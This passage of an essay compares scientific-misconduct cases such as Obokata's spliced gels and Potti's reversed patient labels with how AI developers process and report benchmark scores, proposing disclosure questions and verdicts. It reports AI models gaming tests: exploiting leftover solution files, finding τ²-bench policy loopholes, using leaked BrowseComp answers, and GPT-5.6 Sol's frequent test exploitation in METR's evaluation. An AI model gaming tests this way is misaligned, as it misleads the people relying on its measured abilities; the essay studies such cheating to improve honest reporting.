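Obokata also argued that she had not meant to mislead anyone. RIKEN's rules exclude mistakes made without *akui*, a word that usually means malice. The committee read the word in its legal sense, as knowledge of the facts. It reasoned that rules covering only people who wanted to do harm could not protect the reliability of papers.

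The committee also had unusually good evidence of what Obokata knew. In 2012 she had submitted a similar paper to *Science*, which rejected it. One reviewer had noticed spliced lanes and explained that authors normally put thin white lines between lanes from different gels. Cyranoski (2014) reported on the review letter for *Nature*'s news blog. Seven months after the warning, she submitted the gel to *Nature* without any lines. Obokata said that she had not studied the comments closely, but the committee did not believe her, partly because she had prepared a revised version of the paper in December 2012.

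The other misconduct finding concerned photographs of teratomas, tumors that stem cells form when injected into mice. The paper presented the tumors as the product of acid-treated spleen cells from week-old mice, but the photographs came from Obokata's doctoral research, in which she had put bone marrow cells from older mice under mechanical stress. RIKEN called this fabrication. Obokata called both faults "benevolent mistakes", according to The Japan Times' *Obokata falsified data in STAP papers* (2014).

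An honest mix-up was more plausible here. Obokata had found the error herself and reported it before the bloggers did, and she offered other photographs as the correct ones. But she and a senior colleague had at first described the problem as a confusion between spleen and bone marrow, without mentioning the different treatment, and the notebook pages she cited for the correct photographs had no dates and did not identify the samples.

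The committee objected mainly to how she had handled the images. She had kept them in assembled slides without labels and pasted the whole set from one manuscript into the next. She had noticed leftover lettering on the pictures, a sign that they came from somewhere else. The committee concluded that she knew they might belong to a different experiment and used them anyway, which would be recklessness under the US definitions.

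The remaining four problems did not lead to misconduct findings. The Hospitalist's *Investigation suggests misconduct in STAP study* (2014) reports that RIKEN treated two as mishandled data and two as errors. RIKEN's *Interim report on the investigation of the Obokata et al. articles* (2014) explains that, in one case, nothing contradicted the authors' explanation that it was an oversight. The same committee could therefore distinguish bad figures from misconduct in the same papers.

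### Anil Potti: reversed labels in a cancer predictor

Anil Potti, a cancer researcher at Duke University, reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2006 that gene activity could predict which chemotherapy drug would work for a patient. His team compared laboratory cell lines that a drug killed easily with others that resisted it, and picked the genes whose activity differed most. They built a formula from those genes and tested it on tumors from patients whose response to the drug was known. Duke then started three clinical trials that used such predictors to choose patients' treatments.

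Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, biostatisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center, tried to reproduce the method because their colleagues wanted to use it. The published description was incomplete, so they inferred what the Duke team had done from the public data and the reported results, an approach they called forensic bioinformatics.

For several drugs, their list of important genes matched Duke's only after they shifted every entry by one row. A header line had probably misaligned the gene names and the measurements. Even after this shift, the analysis did not produce a few genes that the paper had singled out as biologically meaningful. Elsewhere, the Duke team had swapped the labels for "sensitive" and "resistant", so a predictor built on them would recommend a drug to the patients it was least likely to help.

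Baggerly and Coombes published their first criticisms in 2007 and five case studies in 2009. They did not accuse anyone of fraud. They observed in the 2009 paper that the most common errors are simple ones, such as a misplaced row. Potti and Joseph Nevins, the senior scientist on the project, had responded to the first criticisms by saying that the statisticians had not followed the original method. Whether a particular patient responded to a drug is a fact that someone could look up, but their response made the dispute sound like a difference of opinion.

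Duke suspended the trials in 2009 and asked outside experts to review the predictors. The experts worked from data the Duke team had supplied and judged the approach sound, and Duke resumed the trials. Their mistake is understandable, because even a careful reanalysis of a file will confirm a false result if someone has changed the labels in it.

The trials stopped for good after *The Cancer Letter*, a trade newsletter, reported in July 2010 that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. Nevins then compared the project's data with the original records, found that they did not match, and began retracting the papers.

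In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity, which enforces Part 93, found that Potti had committed misconduct by reversing the recorded response of 24 of 133 patients in one data set and the recorded cancer recurrence in 46 of 89 samples in another. It also found that he had written in a grant application that 6 of 33 patients responded to a drug, when only 4 had enrolled and none had responded. Potti settled the case without admitting the findings.

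An accident is hard to believe because the changes, according to the Office of Research Integrity, improved the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor had been wrong about all 24 reversed patients, the reversals would have added 24/133, or 18 percentage points, to its accuracy. Reversing 46 of 89 labels at random would have left almost any predictor about as accurate as a coin toss. Whoever made the changes must therefore have taken some account of the predictions.

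Potti's laboratory also faced a complaint in 2008 from Bradford Perez, a medical student who worked there, that the team was removing samples that the predictor classified badly. Suppose a predictor is right about 28 of 40 samples, an accuracy of 70%. Removing eight of the 12 samples it got wrong raises its accuracy to 28 of 32, or 87.5%, even though every remaining data point is genuine.

### A distorted photograph that was not falsification

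Obokata's lawyers cited a 2013 judgment by the Sendai District Court in Japan in a defamation case. One question was whether a scientific paper contained fabricated or falsified data. The author had combined four photographs of a single cross-section into one picture, but forgot to lock the proportions while pasting it into the manuscript, which distorted the published picture by just under 8%.

The court accepted that the picture was inaccurate but held that the paper contained no fabrication or falsification under the education ministry's guidelines, because the author had not deliberately distorted the picture.

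Obokata's lawyers took this to mean that combining several photographs into one does not count as falsification. The RIKEN committee replied that the court had excused a lapse of memory, not the combining of images. The size of the error cannot explain the different outcomes, because the two band sizes in Obokata's gel also differed by about 8%. The committee could also have mentioned that the four photographs in the Sendai case showed parts of one object, so joining them did not invent a relationship between separate experiments.

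Undisclosed splices often lead to a correction. After the STAP scandal, RIKEN's president asked all its laboratories to review their published papers. The Scientist's *RIKEN Review Yields Corrections* reports that the developmental geneticist Haruhiko Koseki, who had served on the STAP committee, and his colleagues corrected images in three papers from 2005, 2006 and 2010. Adding dividing lines was enough to correct the composite images.

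### What decided the cases

Original data mattered in every investigation, but they did not always help the accused. Potti's originals exposed him, and the RIKEN committee used the two complete gels to calculate what Obokata's splice had hidden. For an honest researcher, the originals are the best defense. Sawada and Matsuyama, whose altered blots were discussed earlier, could use theirs to show that the conclusions held. Schön's claim to have observed the behavior he plotted might conceivably have been true of some figures, but he had left himself no way to show it.

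Whether readers can see an alteration affects both the harm it does and what can be inferred about intent. With a white line beside Obokata's control lane, readers would have known to ask whether the two gels were comparable. The line would not have made the comparison valid, and the JCB rules would still have required a control from the same gel, but it is hard to accuse someone of hiding a splice that is marked in the figure. Readers of Potti's papers could not see the altered labels at all, only the accuracy they produced.

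All three researchers had altered evidence that was central to their claims. The control lane helped to establish where the stem cells came from, and the patients' responses determined whether Potti's predictor worked. The test in Part 93 is whether the research record is accurate, regardless of whether a change affected the main conclusion. In practice, the importance of the altered evidence probably still influences the outcome, because people check central figures more carefully and find it harder to believe that the author didn't do the same.

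Investigators rarely have direct evidence of what someone knew. They inferred it from an earlier warning in Obokata's case, from repetition in Schön's, and from the direction of the errors in Potti's. None of these is conclusive alone. A careless person can repeat a mistake, and an author can overlook a reviewer's comment. People are also less likely to look for errors that benefit them, so honest errors can lean in a favorable direction. Direction is strongest as evidence when there are many favorable changes and accidental ones would have gone both ways, as with Potti's reversed labels.

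### The excuse that the finding was true

Schön said that his invented curves represented behavior he had seen. Obokata said that a clearer control did not change the result. Both excused problems with their evidence by claiming that the finding was true.

A figure is useful to readers only if it would have looked different had the claim been false. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. A genuine gel would show a certain band 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. After seeing the band, the reader should raise the probability to

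$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

Now suppose the author is convinced of the claim and will paste in the band if it fails to appear. The reader will see a band either way, so the probability should stay at 50%. The claim may well be true, but the figure is no longer evidence for it. A reader who doesn't know about the pasting will still raise the probability to 90%.

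The excuse is partly valid when the author has other, sound evidence. The author could have published that evidence in the first place, and the journal can often repair the paper by printing it. If the finding survives, that is a good reason to correct the paper rather than retract it. It doesn't show whether the original figure was honest, and checking the finding is more reliable than trusting the author's confidence in it.

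Obokata's lawyers asked the committee to wait for RIKEN's attempt to reproduce STAP cells before deciding. The committee refused, because a successful experiment in 2014 could not change what the published images had shown. *Nature* published the retraction of both papers that July. Another RIKEN panel began genetic tests on the surviving samples in September and concluded that the supposed STAP stem cells had come from embryonic stem cells, according to Bioscience Technology's *Mystery lingers over STAP acid bath stem cells* (2015).

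## How to test a processing step and what to disclose

The image rules and the misconduct cases suggest six questions to ask about any processing step in an AI evaluation:

1. Did the evaluators fix the rule before they saw the results?
2. Did they apply it alike to all items, runs and models?
3. Does the step hide anything a reader would use?
4. Can readers see where results from different sources meet?
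5. Does the report state the step and its effect on the score?
6. Could someone undo the step from the raw record?

These questions and the four verdicts below are a new proposal, not an established standard. The most similar work appears to be *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that carry out research on their own. Under its grading rules, a system commits fabrication if it inflates its results by using a different model design for each dataset without disclosing this. Under US misconduct rules, this would more likely count as falsification, since the system has made up no data. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) is also related. It lists 44 ways to produce an unreliable result, compiled from the research literature and company announcements.

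### The reasons for each question

An evaluator who picks a rule after seeing the results can pick it for its effect, as Babbage's cook picked observations. The 500-task example leaves plenty of room for this. The evaluator can count the 20 crashes as failures or leave them out, and has three ways to treat the ten passes flagged as cheating:

| | Crashes count as failures | Crashes left out |
|---|---|---|
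| Flagged passes count as passes | 300/500 = 60.0% | 300/480 = 62.5% |
| Flagged passes left out | 290/490 = 59.2% | 290/470 = 61.7% |
| Flagged passes count as failures | 290/500 = 58.0% | 290/480 = 60.4% |

Someone could make a case for any of the six scores. The highest is 4.5 points above the lowest, about twice the standard error.

The best protection is preregistration, which means writing down the plan before the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends approving the experiments and even a draft of the report before anyone connects the model. It also recommends adjusting prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and taking the final score from another, typically 20% to 30% of the items. With the 500 tasks, that would leave 100 to 150 for the final score and roughly double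 the standard error, to between 4.0 and 4.9 points. Preregistration can't cover everything, because some faults only appear in the logs. If evaluators add a rule later, they should say so, and ideally someone who hasn't seen the grades should write it.

The question about equal treatment comes from the JCB's rule that any adjustment to brightness or contrast must apply to the whole image. An evaluator who checks only some of the grades makes the mistake this rule is meant to prevent. Suppose the grader in the example is wrong about 5% of the 300 passes and 5% of the 180 failures. A developer who rechecks only the failures finds nine that should have passed, and the score rises to 309 out of 500, or 61.8%. Rechecking the passes as well would turn 15 of them into failures and give 294, or 58.8%. Rechecking only the failures therefore moves the score further from the correct one, even though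 each correction is right.

Equal treatment of different models is harder to define. Leech and colleagues point out that giving every model the same prompt isn't necessarily fair, because a prompt may suit one model better than another. But if prompts can differ, developers can quietly put more work into the prompt for their own model.

Whether a step hides something useful depends on the reader, which is why the JCB forbids removing even bands that the author considers irrelevant. A researcher who wants to know how well the model writes code may not need to know about the 20 crashes, but a company that plans to use the same software would. Counting the ten flagged passes as failures gives a better measure of coding ability, but without a note it also hides from safety reviewers that the model cheated in one of every 30 passes.

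Obokata's control lane shows why to ask about joins, since readers assumed that it came from the same gel as the other lanes. Readers will also assume that a single score comes from one test under one set of conditions. If the developer reruns the 20 crashed tasks a week later with more memory, the report should say which results came from which conditions. The same applies to human scores. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RE-Bench, a benchmark that compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering. Its "32-hour" human result is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, and no expert worked for 32 hours.

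Authors who change an image's gamma must say so in the legend, but an evaluator should also state how much a processing step changed the score, because readers often can't work that out. In MLE-bench, another benchmark that Zhang and colleagues describe, models enter 75 past data science competitions. OpenAI's o1-preview reached the standard for a medal in 16.9% of its attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed 1 − 0.831⁸ of the time, or about 77%. In fact, at least one of eight succeeded only 34.1% of the time, probably because the model kept succeeding at the same competitions and failing at the others. A reader who knew only the 34.1% and the number of attempts could not have calculated the 16.9%.

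The last question is whether the step can be undone, so that the score can be recalculated without it. This question comes from the cases of Schön, who had deleted his measurements, and of Sawada and Matsuyama, who had kept theirs. An evaluator who changes a grade should therefore keep the old grade beside the new one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also advises evaluators to keep the logs of any model used as a grader, and a list of the settings they tried and discarded, with their reasons.

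### Four verdicts

A bad answer to one question doesn't condemn a step. The answers together should lead to one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Image example | Example with the 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Readers lose nothing if the report describes the step only in general terms | Brightening a whole blot with every band still visible | Turning 300 passes out of 500 into 60.0% |
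| Acceptable if disclosed | The step could change a reader's conclusion, but a reader who knows the step and its effect can allow for it | Joining lanes of one gel with a line between them | Counting the ten flagged passes as failures and giving the score both ways |
| Misleading despite disclosure | The result still invites a conclusion that the evidence does not support | Comparing protein levels across two gels with a line between them | Leaving out crashes and ranking the resulting 62.5% above a rival's 61.0%, which counts them as failures, with a footnote |
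| Falsified | Someone has knowingly or recklessly changed or omitted results, so that the record misrepresents the test | Potti's reversed patient labels | Relabeling 20 real failures as crashes and leaving out all 40, for a score of 300/460, or 65.2% |

The rival's 61.0% is a comparator, meaning another model's result shown beside the developer's own. If the developer also counted crashes as failures, its model would score 60.0% and rank second. A good footnote would let a careful reader work this out, but the ranking would still be wrong, and the developer could easily have fixed it by reporting 60.0%.

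A processing step is not routine just because its effect is small. Some readers would care more about the cheating in the ten flagged passes than about the 2-point difference in the score.

If a developer doesn't disclose a step that disclosure would have made acceptable, the usual remedy is a correction, such as the dividing lines that Koseki and his colleagues added to their old figures. The omission becomes falsification if it gives readers a false account of the test and someone knew this or ignored the risk. Outsiders can rarely establish what anyone knew, and without that evidence they should say only that the published result misrepresents the raw record. An honest mistake, such as the wrong model name that Anthropic corrected on its figures, is not falsification.

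Without the raw record, nobody can reach any of these verdicts with much confidence. Readers should then treat the score as unsupported, without assuming the developer was dishonest.

### Where the comparison with images fails

An editor can ask to see the original film of a blot, but an AI evaluation has no single original because a model's outputs vary between runs. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gave models from seven companies the same roughly 100 short tests every day from August 17 to 31, 2026. The scores varied enough to change the rankings, and the top three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5) frequently swapped places. Chance alone would cause some swapping on such a small benchmark, but companies also change their models after release. Leech and colleagues cite a dataset of 63 commercial AI services in which more than 60% showed substantial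 changes in performance over time.

A lower score on a second test is therefore weak evidence that the first score was dishonest, and a matching score doesn't prove that it was honest. Biologists face this problem too, since no two gels look exactly alike. A bigger difference from biology is that tests of AI models are often easy to repeat. A developer who runs a benchmark five times has five genuine results and can publish the best one without altering anything. Comparing the published score with the logs of that run wouldn't show that the developer had picked it from five, so the raw record has to include the other four runs.

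The company that tests an AI model is often also the one selling it. Biologists benefit from good results too, but a journal editor can demand their originals and refuse to publish the paper. No editor has that power over a system card. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), cites cases from other industries as warnings. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its own diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. These may be better precedents than a spliced gel for a company testing its own product. The paper also notes that AI companies test models and write reports under intense time pressure, which makes honest mistakes more likely.

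A developer may have good reasons to keep the raw record private. Logs from a test on biological weapons could contain dangerous instructions, and logs from any test could reveal trade secrets. Publishing test items also risks contamination, which happens when items or answers reach a model before or during a test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the international AAIMES Network on the Canadian government's website, suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the model's developer. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer give sensitive details to an independent party and publish that party's statement about them.

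Under these arrangements, it is enough if someone independent can undo a processing step. But a developer with something to hide can also cite safety or trade secrets, so a report that withholds its records and names no one who has seen them deserves less trust.

### A check against 44 questionable practices

Leech and colleagues sort most of their 44 practices into contamination, cherrypicking and misreporting. Another ten make results hard to reproduce, and two amplify the effect of other practices. They think 26 of the 44 could plausibly happen by accident. They did not measure how common any of the practices are.

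The six questions work best on cherrypicking. One form, which Leech and colleagues call "hacking", is choosing, after seeing the results, shared test conditions that favor one's own model, such as the harness, the prompt or the part of the benchmark used. Asking when the evaluators fixed the rule should expose this. Another form, "nerfing", is weakening the competing models, for instance by putting less effort into their prompts. The question about equal treatment covers this. The questions about hidden information and the raw record cover several other practices, including leaving unfavorable results unpublished and withholding test settings.

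The six questions are much less useful for detecting contamination. Eight of the ten contamination practices happen during data collection or training, before the evaluation produces any record. Leech and colleagues report that one exposure to the coding benchmark HumanEval raised the score of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 74.4% to 89.0%. The logs of the test after that exposure would look clean, and an evaluator could answer all six questions well. Rossner and Yamada's rules similarly did not cover misleading microscope settings. A report therefore has to cover contamination separately.

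The questions also do not cover exaggerated claims. A developer can properly report a score on school mathematics problems and still describe it as proof of general reasoning.

### Whether full reporting would be enough

Leech and colleagues question whether inadequate reporting is the only fundamental problem, because readers can't make sense of everything researchers might report. Full reporting would in theory let readers correct for any cherrypicking and recognize cheating, but supplementary information can run to hundreds of pages. Developers also usually keep their training data secret, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer.

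The logs are too long for most readers to check. At ten minutes per log, the 500 tasks would take one person more than 80 hours. Length matters less for specialists, since only one of them has to find the problem. Baggerly and Coombes found the errors in Potti's work from public data that few doctors would ever have examined. Software also helps more than it did in 2024. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now recommends using language models to search logs for cheating and having people check a sample of what the models flag.

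Neither specialists nor software can find what a developer has left out, so the point about secret training data still holds. Full reporting also can't make up for a misleading headline. Ganhotra's imagined engineering director saw one number on a slide and would never have opened an appendix. Developers should therefore put a short disclosure beside the score and make the full record available to anyone willing to check it.

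### What a disclosure should contain

A disclosure that answers the six questions needs the following:

- the exact model variant, its settings and any safety filters active during the test
- the benchmark version, the number of items in it and the number the model attempted
- the harness, the limits on time and computing resources, and the number of runs, including discarded ones
- for each processing step, the rule, when the evaluators adopted it, how many results it affected, and the score with and without it
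- the origin of any result that the evaluators did not produce themselves
- the uncertainty of the score
- what the developer knows about contamination
- who ran the test and what they stand to gain from the result
- who holds the raw record, who may inspect it, and what the report withholds and why

For the 500-task example, a developer could write:

> The model passed 290 of 500 coding tasks, or 58.0% (95% confidence interval 53.7% to 62.3%). We tested the version that customers receive, with its safety filters on. We ran the full benchmark only once, with one attempt per task, and tested no other variant on it. The appendix lists the harness, settings and resource limits. Our software crashed on 20 tasks before the model gave an answer. We had decided before the test to count crashes as failures. Leaving them out would give 290 of 480, or 60.4%. A reviewer then read all the logs and found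 ten passes in which the model had exploited the test, for example by using a solution file left on the machine. We count these as failures, a rule we adopted after seeing the results. Counting them as passes would give 300 of 500, or 60.0%. We searched our training data for the 500 tasks and found no exact copies, but we cannot rule out reworded ones. We developed this model and sell access to it. We have kept all outputs, logs and original grades. An independent testing institute has a copy and has confirmed the counts above. We do not publish the logs because they contain solutions to the tasks.

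This takes about 200 words. A chart has room for much less, but its caption could still read "58.0%, counting crashes and cheating as failures; 62.5%, excluding crashes and counting cheating as passes". The second figure is the most favorable of the six in the earlier table, so readers can see how much the choice of rules changes the score.

The developer could also have reported 60.0% as the main score and 58.0% as the alternative. That would be acceptable, although a buyer is unlikely to want copied solutions to count.

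### How current standards compare

In January 2026, NIST introduced a draft called AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. One of its three parts covers analyzing and reporting results. The international network's guidance builds on this draft and comes close to addressing how a processing step affects the score. It recommends that evaluators who adjust a test repeatedly record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. But the guidance is for independent testers, and the scores buyers see often come from developers.

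McCaslin and colleagues' standard, STREAM, is more demanding about what a report must contain. It has 28 criteria, and a reviewer gives each one a full point, half a point or nothing, counting only information in the report itself. For full credit, a developer who used only part of a benchmark must state how many items the original had and how it chose the subset. Developers must also report the number of runs, what results would have proved their conclusions wrong, and whether they preregistered those conditions.

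STREAM's first version covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It measures the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it well. Its checklist has no criterion specifically for excluded runs or changed grades. It also leaves out trials that measure how much AI helps people with a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for those trials and warns that researchers often fail to report departures from their original plan.

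The evaluation cards of Reuel and colleagues collect published results automatically and show readers which details are missing. They deliberately give no grades and set no pass mark. They also don't cover decisions made before and during a test, such as a fix partway through, which belong in separate records such as preregistrations. But the field for a link to a preregistration was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the collection, so many of the decisions covered by the six questions probably have no public record.

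Developers disclosed fewer test settings than outside testers in the same collection. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported a result. The outside parties gave 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, on average, and the developers gave none. The collection draws partly on leaderboards and may miss settings that a developer gave only in the text of a system card.

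*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, supports the same conclusion. It scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society. Most companies tested their main models extensively but often said too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so the contamination line in the model disclosure above would go beyond common practice.

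The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stricter marking may explain part of the fall. The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and it set a higher bar for several of them, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74% the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude from this spread that transparency depends mostly on how much priority a company gives it.

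## Removing test items and excluding runs

A score such as 60.0% is the number of passes divided by the number of results counted. Evaluators can reduce the number counted by removing an item for every model, or by excluding a single run and keeping the item. They usually do this because the item is faulty or contaminated, the model cheated or refused, or the software crashed. Any of these can be a good reason, but excluding results can raise a score without a change in what the model did.

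### What leaving out a result assumes

In the 500-task example, the score is 58.0% if the developer counts the ten flagged passes as failures and 59.2% if it drops those runs. If it drops the 20 crashes instead, the score is 62.5%.

Dropping a run looks neutral, because the evaluator doesn't have to guess how the model would have done. But the arithmetic contains a guess anyway. A score of 59.2% is what the model would have got on all 500 tasks if it had honestly passed 59.2% of the ten it cheated on:

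$$\frac{290 + 0.592 \times 10}{500} \approx 0.592$$

Likewise, reporting 62.5% means assuming that the model would have passed 12.5 of the 20 crashed tasks. Nobody knows the real number, but it must be between 0 and 20, so the score without crashes would have been between 60.0% and 64.0%.

The guess is reasonable if the dropped tasks resemble the others, but often they don't. A model probably cheats more on tasks it can't solve honestly, and a long task gives the software more time to crash. If the model cheated on all ten tasks because they were too hard for it, 58.0% is correct and 59.2% is too high.

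### Faulty items

A test item is faulty if a correct answer can fail or a wrong answer can pass. A fair rule removes an item because of a fault that a reviewer can point to in the item itself, whatever grade the model got. But evaluators tend to look for faults among the items a model failed, because a strong model's wrong answer makes them suspicious.

Suppose reviewers read only the 180 failures in the example and find 25 faulty items. Removing them makes the score 300 out of 475, or 63.2%. If the reviewers also read the passes and remove ten faulty items among them, the score is 290 out of 465, or 62.4%. About a quarter of the gain from reviewing only the failures therefore came from not checking the passes, even though all 25 removals were justified.

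Finding 25 faulty items among the failures and ten among the passes is not suspicious in itself, because tests that reject correct answers produce failures. Whether the procedure was fair depends on where the reviewers looked for faults. If reading all 300 passes is impractical, they can read 60 chosen at random. Two faulty items among the 60 would suggest about ten among the 300, a rough estimate but much better than assuming there are none.

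OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was one-sided in this way. The company had built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the audit, which covered 138 of those tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to have serious faults.

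In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task came from a change that added a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, but the tests import it, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining seven had other faults.

The best published score at the time was 80.9%, or about 405 tasks. If the model with that score had failed all 82 faulty tasks, its developer could have removed them and reported 405 out of 418, or about 97%. OpenAI instead stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to stop too. Checking only the tasks that models failed is enough to show that a benchmark is broken, but not to correct a score.

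OpenAI's evidence of contamination included its own models. A sceptic might still notice that OpenAI wasn't in first place. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published the same month, GPT-5.2 scores 80.0% and the older Claude Opus 4.5 scores 80.9%, a gap well within sampling error.

OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken. Software engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

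This audit also checked for tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose that as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The best models must have passed some broken tasks. A score of 80.3%, the highest that OpenAI mentions, leaves about 144 failures. Even if all 144 were on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks.

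Removing the same items for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose a second model also passes 300 of the 500 tasks in the example, but a different set of 300. Of the 25 faulty items that reviewers found among the first model's failures, the second model passed ten, perhaps by guessing what the tests required. Without those 25 items, the first model scores 300 out of 475, or 63.2%, and the second scores 290 out of 475, or 61.1%. The two models were tied before reviewers chose the exclusions by reading only the first model's failures. Reviewers should read both models' failures, or pick items to check without looking at any model's results.

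Evaluators sometimes drop a whole section of a benchmark. Anthropic left the airline section of τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents, out of its Opus 4.6 results because the test's owners had not yet fixed the policy loopholes that Opus 4.5 had found. Anthropic gave this reason, and it is sound, but readers see only the retail and telecom scores, 91.9% and 99.3%. When OpenAI published all three scores for GPT-5, the airline score was the lowest, at 62.6%. Anthropic could have published its airline score with a warning about the loopholes.

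### Contaminated items and leaked answers

Under a fair rule, evaluators identify contaminated items from evidence other than the grade, such as a search of the training data, and remove them whether the model passed or failed. Suppose a search shows that 40 of the 500 tasks are contaminated, and the model passed 34 of them. Without those 40, its score is 266 out of 460, or 57.8%. The model's 85% on the contaminated tasks is also worth publishing, because the gap between the two scores suggests how much the exposure helped, unless the contaminated tasks were easier.

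Unfairness in removing test items or excluding runs is hard to spot, because a developer that never looks for problems has nothing to remove. Readers can infer little from a lack of exclusions unless the report describes how the developer looked for problems.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning referred to the parameter and identified roughly which software release had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task, with up to 15 exchanges to draw out details. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task.

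Removing only those tasks would not have fixed the benchmark. A model may have learned from a solution even if it can't recite it, so the remaining tasks could still have been contaminated. Retiring the benchmark was the better choice. For AIME 2025, a high school mathematics competition, Anthropic instead published a score of 99.79% for Opus 4.6 and warned that contamination might have inflated it. The warning is honest, but readers can't tell from it how large any inflation was.

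Contamination can also happen during the test, when a model with web access finds the answers online. Evaluators have a better remedy for this, because they can block the page and ask the question again.

Anthropic dealt with such leaks on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require a model to search the web. In March 2026 it ran an improved detector over results it had already published for two models and found answers that the models had reached in unintended ways. The system cards for Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the corrections:

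| Model and setup | Newly flagged | What Anthropic did | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | Marked all as incorrect | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and reran; 8 still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | Marked all as incorrect | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and reran; 5 still correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

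All four corrections are small, and all lowered Anthropic's own scores. Anyone can check them because the company gave the counts. Each question is worth 0.079 points, so losing three answers should lower Opus 4.6's score by about 0.24 points, which it did. Sonnet 4.6 with several agents lost six answers, which should lower its score by 0.47 points, but the score fell by 0.55, or seven answers. The changelog doesn't explain the seventh. It is probably a slip, and nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed it without the counts.

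Anthropic treated the setups differently. If it had marked all 11 flagged answers from the Opus 4.6 team of agents as incorrect, the team's score would have been 85.9%, and its lead over the single agent would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent setup. As a result, the same system card's chart of how accuracy rises as the model is allowed to use more text now combines one rechecked point with others that were not rechecked. Anthropic disclosed all of this, so the step is acceptable, but applying one rule to every setup would have been better.

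On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, Anthropic's procedure came closer to that. Anthropic blocked known sources of the answers, had a model check every transcript for signs of a leak, and had people review those it flagged. It counted confirmed cases as incorrect. An improved detector later found three more, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

### Cheating in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

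A few cheating runs barely change most scores. But in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, the result changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's "50% time horizon." The researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to do it. They then run the model on each task several times and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

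A curve of this kind has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. The task suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and each attempt either passes or fails.

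GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the tests at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but this time it published the result of all three possible treatments:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
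| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

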